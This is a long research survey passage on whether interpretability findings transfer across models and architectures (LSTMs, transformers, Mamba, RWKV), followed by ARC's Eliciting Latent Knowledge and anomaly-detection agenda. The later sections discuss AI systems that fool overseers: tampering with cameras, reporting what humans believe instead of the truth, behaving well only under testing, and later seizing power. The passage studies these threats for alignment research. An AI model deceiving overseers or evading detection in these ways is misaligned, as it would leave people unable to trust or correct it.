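Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "correctness". Armstrong and colleagues' direction separates right from wrong answers already written in the prompt, while Usama and Chang's probe predicts whether a model is about to get a problem right. The first kind of information could transfer well and the second badly without any contradiction. Armstrong and colleagues used their direction only to rank answers, not to steer the target model, so their results don't show that the model uses it.

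CKA and linear maps can also give conflicting results for the same pair of models. In the following example, each model's state is two numbers, and the table gives their values on four problems.

| Model | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, −10, −10 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| B | 10, 10, −10, −10 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |

Models A and B have a CKA of 0.9999 because the first number in each model's state dominates the calculation. Their second numbers are unrelated, and no linear map can predict B's second number from A's state. If the second number determined the answer, a researcher who relied on CKA would miss this difference. Models A and C have a CKA of 0.02, but a linear map converts A's state into C's exactly by dividing the first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10. Transfer can therefore succeed in late layers even when CKA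 is low, and it isn't guaranteed in early layers where CKA is high.

The problem with random networks affects congruity less, because congruity compares the distance between two models with the distance between variants of the same model. A similarity that all transformers share would affect both distances. But Sun and Toneva's result for GPT-2 and Pythia covers only the procedure for one task, and two models that use different procedures for that task could still share a refusal direction.

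Researchers still disagree about whether the steps of a model's reasoning carry over to other models. Armstrong and colleagues steered only refusal, and Usama and Chang's evidence that late processing differs rests mainly on the doubtful 0.274. The John-and-Mary task would allow a more direct test. Researchers could find the direction for the repeated name's position in one Pythia model, transfer it to another Pythia model and to GPT-2, and swap values along it. If congruity tracks the algorithm, the swaps should change the answers as predicted in the second Pythia model and fail more often in GPT-2.

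## Whether findings survive a change of architecture

The transfer studies in the previous section all compared one transformer with another. When the architecture changes too, a researcher has to check separately whether the question still makes sense, whether the method still works and whether the answer is the same. Subject-verb agreement is a good first example because researchers have studied it in models since recurrent networks were the standard design.

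### Subject-verb agreement from recurrent networks to transformers

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps, could learn this. They trained one with 50 units to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of test sentences, but errors rose to 17.6% when four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb.

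In "Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" (2016), an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and the paper concluded that word prediction was not enough to learn subject-verb agreement. By 2018, other researchers had contradicted that conclusion by training LSTM language models that came close to human accuracy.

Linzen and colleagues also plotted the activity of single units. One unit's activity tracked the grammatical number of the first noun in "The toys of the boy", but switched to that of the second noun in "The toys that the boy", where "boy" is the subject of the next verb. The plots showed what the unit's activity varied with, but not whether the network used that activity.

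Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of the 1,300 units in an LSTM language model to zero, one at a time. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently lowered accuracy to about chance on sentences where the subject and a later noun differed in number. The table shows the percentage of verbs the model got right.

| Start of sentence | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
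|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | Fell by under 10% |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | Fell by under 10% | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | Fell by under 10% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | Fell by under 10% | Fell by under 10% |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues explained how they work from the LSTM's update rule, in which C is the content of a unit's memory cell and N is the new candidate content:

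C(now) = f × C(before) + i × N

output = o × tanh(C(now))

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o take values between 0 and 1. In an idealised version, when the network reads "boy", unit 988 has f = 0, which clears its cell, and i = 1, which stores "singular". While the network reads "near the cars", f is 1 and i is 0, so the plural noun cannot overwrite the cell. Just before the verb, o opens and the stored number reaches the output. Another unit, whose activity shows whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb, is strongly connected to the two number units.

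Removing either unit does little harm when the subject and verb are close together. Many other units also encode grammatical number, but only that of the most recent noun, which is enough in easy sentences.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took Lakretz and colleagues' sentence templates, extended them and gave them to transformers. They changed one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with a subject of the other number, and measured:

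effect = (wrong-to-right ratio after the change / ratio before) − 1

The ratio is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. If changing a neuron raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.15, the neuron's effect is 0.5.

This test used the same question and nearly the same method, but the answers matched only in part. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL used one mechanism only when the subject and verb were adjacent and another across different structures, which resembles the LSTM's division between short and long distances. XLNet, a transformer trained on many different word orders, used a single mechanism in all these cases, so the division does not depend simply on whether a model has attention. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, again found separate sets of neurons for subjects adjacent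 to the verb and subjects separated from it.

A finding about behaviour held up better across the two architectures. When a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, the LSTM did better with plural subjects than with singular ones, and GPT-2 also preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects. Both groups of researchers suggest that the plural verb form, which is also the infinitive, acts as a default in English. If so, the two architectures show the same pattern because they learned from the same language.

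Some transformers carry grammatical number along a single dimension, though not in a single unit like the LSTM's unit 776. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an attention head in a Gemma model that writes the subject's number into the state at the last word along one direction. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) narrowed the main route for agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head, through which the signal also passes along one dimension.

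Yao and colleagues' result also shows how quickly an answer that names parts can go out of date. They followed Pythia-1B through training and scored its parts using the agreement gap G, the difference in log probability between the two verb forms:

necessity = (G − G with the part set to its average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the part swapped) / (G − G for the other sentence)

Suppose G is 3 for "The key to the cabinet" and −3 for "The keys to the cabinet". If replacing a part's value with its average lowers G for the first sentence to 0.6, the part is 80% necessary. If replacing that value with the one from the second sentence lowers G to −1.8, the part is 80% sufficient.

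The model got both sentences right in 99.0% of such pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and in 94.8% at the end, but the parts responsible kept changing. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number early in training, and a different head carried it later. Reaching 50% on both measures took about 42 neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, though most of the 21 were in all three sets. A list of heads made early in training would have been wrong by the end, even though the model was the same and its behaviour had changed little.

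A description of what a mechanism does is more likely to survive a change of architecture. Yao and colleagues say that any mechanism for agreement must recognise the subject's number, carry it to the verb and favour the matching form. The LSTM and the transformers all fit this description but carry the number differently. An LSTM has to hold it in its state while processing "to the cabinet", because it cannot access earlier positions. A transformer can leave it at "keys" until an attention head retrieves it. If a probe found no subject number at "cabinet", that would therefore be a serious objection to the account of the LSTM but not to that of the transformer.

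Comparisons between parts of a model are harder to extend to other architectures. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), for example, measures how much each attention head affects agreement in different languages, then correlates the results head by head. This works because one model, with one set of heads, handles all the languages. An LSTM has no attention heads, so its parts can't be matched with that model's heads in the same way.

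### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate about attention weights concerned a single mechanism. An attention weight seems to measure how much a model relied on a word, so researchers often presented the weights as explanations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on top.

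For example, suppose attention combines three words whose values are 2, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 1.4. Swapping the first two weights gives the same sum, so we cannot determine from the output which of the two words the model "really" attended to.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that the trained weights can still be informative even if other weights would also work. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so a researcher who replaces the weights for one input at a time has more freedom than training would allow. Barez and colleagues describe the wider debate as one about whether attention was enough to explain a model's internals.

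Later work on agreement gives some reason for caution. Finlayson and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2's attention heads, but got no consistent, interpretable results. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests more directly whether four heads in GPT-2 small affect behaviour. Earlier researchers had linked these heads to agreement because, at a verb, their largest attention weight fell on the subject more often than a simple baseline predicted. The paper keeps that evidence separate from evidence about the heads' effects, which it measures with sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed.

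Mamba has no attention weights, so the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output does not apply to it directly. The debate could be repeated for the attention-like matrices that researchers have derived from Mamba's equations. But people cared about attention weights because they wanted to know which words the output depends on, and researchers can study that without attention. They can change or block a word's contribution in both transformers and Mamba, although tests of factual recall in Mamba showed that the available interventions differ.

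### Steering and reading recurrent models

In 2024, several groups applied methods developed on transformers to newer recurrent designs. The results are now dated, since they cover models of at most about 7 billion parameters, but they are still useful because they test whether different kinds of method work on another architecture.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent design that uses a form of linear attention. Steering worked in both without any change to the method. Across seven behaviours, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, hardly changed in either model. These figures are for whichever layer had the biggest effect,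 so they probably overstate what a developer would get from a layer chosen beforehand.

Researchers can also steer recurrent models by changing the state they carry from token to token. Paulo and colleagues ran RWKV on the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", took the difference between the two resulting states, and added half of it to the state at the last token before the model's response. When asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. They made this change only once, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every token during generation. In tests on the seven behaviours, steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

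The second method, the tuned lens, reads a model's provisional prediction at each layer. For a state h, researchers learn a matrix A and a vector b so that:

provisional prediction = the model's usual decoding step applied to Ah + b

In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved from layer to layer. The method relies on the residual stream, which all of these models have. Predictions from early layers differed, and in Mamba they were mostly the word that the model had just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of the same table of vectors for input and output words, a design choice separate from its recurrence.

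For the third test, they fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes to find the right answer using prompts that named "Alice" instead. On hard questions with "Bob", a probe based on differences between averages had an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, averaged over 11 tasks. In both models, its AUROC was close to perfect on sentiment and about 0.5, or chance, on modular arithmetic. They did not run this test on RWKV.

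For these methods, the question, the procedure and the general size of the effect all carried over when the architecture changed. None of the methods requires researchers to trace a computation from one part of the model to another.

### Locating facts and names in Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* aimed to trace a computation, and compared Mamba-2.8B with a Pythia transformer of the same size. To find where a model recalls that Michael Jordan played basketball, the researchers used causal tracing with a prompt about Pelé instead of the usual noise.

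In both models, the states that mattered for recall were at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The change of architecture therefore affected which component performs recall more than where in the sentence recall happens. Mamba has no MLPs, the usual target of the editing method ROME, so the researchers tried three of Mamba's weight matrices instead. All three could be edited, and the matrix that writes each layer's output into the residual stream gave the best results.

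The study also replaced each model's processing after the subject's name with a single linear map for each relation, such as "plays the sport of". These maps reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

One method did not carry over from transformers to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can stop the word "Jordan" from passing information directly to the last word by setting a single attention weight to zero. Mamba mixes neighbouring words through a convolution and then a non-linear function before it updates its state, so researchers could not easily remove what one word had contributed to another. They could only replace a word's contribution with an average, which blocked it from reaching every later word.

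Blocking the subject in this way hurt recall in the early layers, where the model seems to assemble the name, and at layers 43 to 48, where it seems to pass the fact on. This resembles findings in transformers. But the researchers could not isolate the role of the last word, because the block also disturbed all the words in between. Whether information passes directly from one word to another is a meaningful question for Mamba, but this method could not answer it.

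The researchers suggest that recall happens at the end of the name because of the task, whatever the architecture. A model that reads from left to right cannot recognise "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", which is also when recognition first becomes useful. If they are right, the finding should hold for other left-to-right models, but their explanation gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a model that sees the whole sentence at once.

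*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes another attempt to trace a computation, using sentences with three names. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, so the next word should be "Lucas". The researchers first blocked every layer from passing task-relevant information between words, then unblocked layers one at a time until the model could do the task again. Every resulting set of unblocked layers included layers 15 and 39.

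They then tried to control the model's answer at layer 39. For each name, they averaged the input to that layer's state-space part at the token after the name, because the layer's convolution shifts names forward by one token. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first, second and third names in a sentence were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in place of the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier names. So Mamba seems to encode a name differently when it has already occurred.

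Intervening on internal states and scoring connections both worked in Mamba, but the findings are hard to compare with those for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small marks the position of the repeated name and uses that position to suppress the name. In Mamba, swapping the first three names did no harm, which might mean that the model does not store their positions there, or that later steps correct a wrong position. The researchers did not settle this or identify a suppression step. Overall accuracy can't show whether the two models use the same procedure, because it varies widely between test set-ups even for one model. For GPT-2 small, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%, far below Wang and colleagues' figure.

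### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for shared concepts without choosing a task. They applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-70M, ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. They then compared every Mamba feature with every Pythia feature:

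J = tokens on which both features are active / tokens on which at least one is active

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a close counterpart in Pythia, and take this as preliminary support for the idea that models trained on similar data learn similar concepts. But they counted a pair as aligned if J was above 0.35, and the highest score for any pair was only 0.411. Two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens share about 519 of them at a J of 0.35 and about 583 at 0.411. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411, so the 99.98% mostly reflects how closely the scores cluster.

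The meaning of 0.35 also depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would have an expected J of about 0.005. If each were active on 52% of tokens, their expected J would be about 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs, which readers would need to judge the result.

The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, which gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. The study looked only for the best Pythia match for each Mamba feature, so at least 20,480 of Pythia's features, or 62.5%, were not the best match for any Mamba feature. The study cannot show whether Mamba has anything like them.

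The difference in dictionary size could also explain the exceptions. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and part of a Spanish film title, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated things, but they recognise that a smaller dictionary could have the same effect. The evidence about the state is also indirect, because they took the activations from Mamba's residual stream rather than from the state itself.

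Researchers can test whether two architectures learn the same features by training sparse autoencoders on both, but the answer is still unknown. A better test would use dictionaries of equal size, match features in both directions, and include random pairs for comparison. Researchers should also intervene on matched features and compare the effects, because features that are active on the same words may still do different things.

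### Where "the activation at this token" needs redefining

The GPT-2, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models discussed above process text from left to right and run every part of every layer once for each token. Some newer designs don't, so researchers studying them have to specify more precisely which activation they are asking about.

| Design | What identifies an activation, besides the layer | Problem when swapping it between two runs |
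|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Token position | Later words can still read unaltered states at earlier words |
| State-space model | Token position, and whether it is in the residual stream or the recurrent state | Swapping the whole recurrent state replaces everything stored in it |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Token position and expert | The expert may not have run on the other input |
| Masked diffusion model | Position and denoising step | The word may not have been chosen yet in one of the runs |
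| Latent-reasoning model | Position and hidden reasoning step | The two runs may do the same work at different steps |

Suppose a neuron in expert 12 of a mixture-of-experts model seems to track whether the subject is singular or plural. If the router sends "key" to expert 12 and "keys" to expert 30, the neuron has no value for the plural sentence, so there is nothing to swap in. Recording the value as zero would wrongly treat a neuron that was not run as inactive. Researchers can still swap the residual stream, which exists for every token, but Barez and colleagues' warning about rerouting applies here. They can address this by running the test twice, once with the original experts held fixed and once with the router selecting experts again. The first run shows the effect through the original experts, and the second also includes any effect of switching experts.

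Masked diffusion models raise a more basic problem because they do not necessarily choose words from left to right. They start from a text in which some or all words are masked and fill them in over several steps. Such a model might choose "are" before its subject, "keys". The verb would then determine the number of the subject, so asking how the model carries number from subject to verb would assume the wrong direction. Asking how the model makes the two words agree avoids this assumption. A researcher would still have to fix the order in which the model fills in the words, or report results separately for each order.

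Existing methods can still be useful for these models. In the experiments on LLaDA and Dream described earlier, causal tracing could be applied to both models, but it was a good guide to where to edit in LLaDA and not in Dream.

Latent-reasoning models do some of their reasoning without writing words, either by feeding an internal vector back in as the next input or by running the same layers repeatedly. These steps produce no words to use as labels when training a probe, so the labels have to come from the problem itself. For (2 + 3) × 4, a researcher could train a probe to detect the intermediate result, 5.

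For an interchange intervention, the researcher also has to match the steps of the two runs. One run might compute the sum at its first hidden step and the other at its second, so swapping their first steps could fail even though both runs use the same procedure. With six hidden steps in each run, the researcher could try all 36 pairings, but trying more pairings makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. The researcher therefore has to choose the pairing on one set of problems and test it on another.

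## Eliciting latent knowledge as a problem stated without architecture

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. They stated the problem with no architecture in mind, whereas the studies of Mamba and other newer designs began with a question or method that researchers had developed on an earlier architecture.

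### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

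Some of the actions it finds may protect the diamond, but others may only make the video look good, for instance by replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a picture of it in front of the lens. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might get around those too.

If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, it must in some sense have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The simplest plan is to train the reporter on cases that people can label with confidence and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they don't understand.

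Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal representation of the diamond's location into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that.

An example shows why the training data cannot distinguish between the reporters. Suppose each reporter gives probability 0.99 to the answer it favours, and the loss on each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the reporter gives to the labelled answer.

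| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in view of the camera | No | No | No | No |
| Picture over the lens, with a visible edge | No | No | No | No |
| Perfect picture over the lens | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like the first three. Both reporters have a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, on each, so it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They disagree only about the perfect picture, which people cannot label reliably. If it were included by mistake, a person would label it "yes", which gives the direct translator a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. In a set of 1,000 examples, one such label would favor the human simulator by raising the direct translator's average loss from 0.010 to 0.015 while leaving the human simulator's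 unchanged.

### Bayes nets in place of a real network

What either reporter would do depends on how the predictor works, so Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's values depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the footage so far, then computes the probabilities of all the other variables, including those for future footage.

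People also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and converts them to one of the values of the person's location variable. The human simulator runs the person's Bayes net on only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage.

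Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier than this. They argue that a training method meant to work for any predictor must also work for one that happens to be a Bayes net, and that messiness would probably make honest reporting harder. They call the task of matching the two sets of variables ontology identification. It resembles the search for an alignment map, with human concepts in place of a proposed algorithm, but it may be harder because the predictor's state might not divide into anything people would recognise as concepts.

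### Proposals and the counterexamples that defeat them

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible predictor and a way people might reason that together could cause the training to produce a bad reporter. Unless the builder can argue convincingly that this scenario is implausible, the builder needs a new proposal. A counterexample counts only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands, even though the model has the knowledge to answer correctly.

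In one proposal, the data is labeled by a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets a higher loss than the direct translator. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

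Another proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor's state. However, specifying where those concepts are may take a long description if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the totals by imagining objects that stay still, flicker or move. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only rules for how objects behave, and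 the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator.

A third idea uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates the predicted footage last, so a reporter that needs the footage is suspicious. The direct translator could stop reading the predictor's computation once that computation represents the robber taking the diamond. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses, as well as for how much computation it does itself. This is like attaching probes at every layer and preferring the earliest one that works.

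To defeat it, the breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter can then answer earlier than an honest one if it says "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

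The complexity and computation penalties depend on how the reporter works as well as on its answers. Christiano and colleagues think something like this is necessary, because many reporters give the same answers in training. ELK therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but it isn't a black-box problem.

### What the neutral wording gains and costs

The formal statement of ELK allows any architecture M, whether a transformer, a state-space model or a design not yet invented, with a loss and a method for minimising it. A solution supplies a modified version of M that performs the original task about as well, uses a similar amount of computation, and can also answer questions. The modified version must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

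M can also be a language model instead of a video predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, though it might call this a superstition if asked. Developers can train the model on answers that people have marked right or wrong, but the rule "say what the marker believes" fits the marks at least as well as "tell the truth".

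Stating the problem this generally sets a very demanding standard, because one conceivable predictor is enough to defeat a proposal, even if no real network would ever resemble it. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works on current systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem can be solved at all.

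Researchers also have no real model to experiment on, because the builder and breaker work with an imagined predictor. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, could disable the heads in their circuit and see what happened. One advantage of working on paper is that the builder and breaker can examine many training methods in the time it would take to implement one.

Progress is also hard to measure. Each counterexample shows where a proposal fails, but no score measures how close a solution is. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

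### What it is for a model to know something

The word "knows" carries much of the weight in the problem statement, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it. They offer a list of signs instead. Several concern the question, which should be about something definite in the world and use words that the model understands. The signs that concern the model's internals are more demanding:

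- Some feature of the computation is reliably correlated with the fact.
- That correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
- On the input in question, the same feature makes the model's output much better than it would be if the fact were otherwise.

A probe could provide evidence for the correlation, but showing that the correlation lowers the loss would take an intervention. Requiring both the correlation and its effect on the loss means that a network doesn't count as knowing everything its input implies, as it would if knowledge were just information in Pimentel and colleagues' sense. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that every case of knowledge shows all these signs, and they don't know how to test for them in general. Such a test could also give more than one answer, since several algorithms can fit the same network equally well.

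There may not always be a fact about what a network knows. Christiano and colleagues describe a hard case, a system that predicts the long-run course of society from principles that don't refer to individual people. It is debatable whether this system knows what a particular person believes, even if someone could derive the answer from its principles.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that thinks in terms of viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should ideally say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner had targeted the guests, the AI should say that miasma was absent. But the paper does not count a mistake here as a failure, because the human concept is too vague. It limits ELK to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone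 who understood what had happened.

They answer the general doubt by arguing that every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. A proposal that failed only in debatable cases would already be a great improvement. This is a good reason to start work without a definition, but it is less helpful to a developer who has trained a reporter and wants to know whether it is honest, because people cannot label the cases that matter most. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty only by building models for which they already know the answer.

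Another doubt is whether a network records the things people care about at all. Whether a reply is manipulative, for example, may depend on someone's intentions and circumstances as much as on the model's computation. ELK avoids most of this difficulty by using plainer questions, such as whether the diamond is there or whether a person has been replaced by an actor. Christiano and colleagues hope reliable answers to these questions would keep people safe while they work out the harder ones themselves.

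### From knowledge to reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next asked why a model makes a prediction, rather than what the model knows. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) returns to the diamond example. Normally the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. After tampering, it makes the same prediction for a different reason. The proposal is to find an explanation for the normal predictions, using cases without tampering, and then check whether that explanation also covers a new case. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm. This method might avoid ontology identification, because nobody has to find the model's concept of a diamond.

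It does require a definition of an explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Filan (2023) discusses in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, was meant to lead to one. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving it, for instance by treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A comment on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* describes these arguments as a way to state which parts of a system one is treating as noise, or as independent of each other, given what one has observed.

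One objection is that an unusual reason is not necessarily bad. In a comment on the proposal, Vaniver argued that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". The vault might stop a thief with a trap that it never used in training, and raising an alarm would then be a mistake. A possible answer is to ask only why the camera shows a diamond. Even if the trap is strange, the camera still shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. This works less well when there is no measurement to explain. A model that behaves well in training to gain power later, and then seizes it, may have acted for the same reason throughout.

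The idea has also been hard to make precise or reliable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of its researchers, nobody has turned the proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

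### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a narrower goal: estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could matter for safety. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all. They would have to be right that the conditions are independent, though. If the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

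ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about every architecture. For any architecture M, it says, there is an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and it must satisfy:

average of (estimate − true average output)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

With ε = 0.1, the estimator can take about as long as 100 runs, and its average squared error must be at most 1% of the variance, which 100 random samples would achieve. The explanation can't just contain the answer, because the estimator must give a separate estimate for each of many randomly chosen contexts.

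The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless it has an explanation of why the other 924 outputs should also be 1. This caution is useful if a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

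These explanations are meant for an algorithm to read, not people. ARC expects them to be potentially as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

Unlike ELK, the conjecture gives ARC a way to measure progress. Researchers can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The evidence so far is mixed and comes mostly from simple cases. In earlier work on rare outputs, described in Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used a model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than the best black-box methods. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a clear success for wide MLPs, in theory and in experiments. Its method computes statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, without running any sample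 inputs.

Those MLPs had random weights, so they had no learned knowledge to elicit. ARC has also reported progress on trained two-layer networks, but these are far from a predictor that models thieves and cameras. The work still depends on architecture, because ARC has to devise an estimator for each one even though the conjecture covers them all. Its researchers say they still learn important lessons every time.

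### Whether the explanations can be found

An explanation of a model may exist but be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training could hide a model's workings that well, nobody could practically recover them from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure appears. It hopes this would take about as much computation as the training itself, though the original problem asked for a solution that added only a small amount.

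In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that such explanations can be found and relied on to reveal a scheming model. Part of the difficulty is deciding what an explanation should derive and what it should accept as a basic fact. One reply compares this to ordinary training, where minimising the loss determines when a model memorises "apples fall down" and "pears fall down" separately and when it learns a theory of falling. A suitable loss for explanations might likewise determine what to derive and what to accept. The comparison makes it plausible that such a loss exists, but ARC still has to find it.

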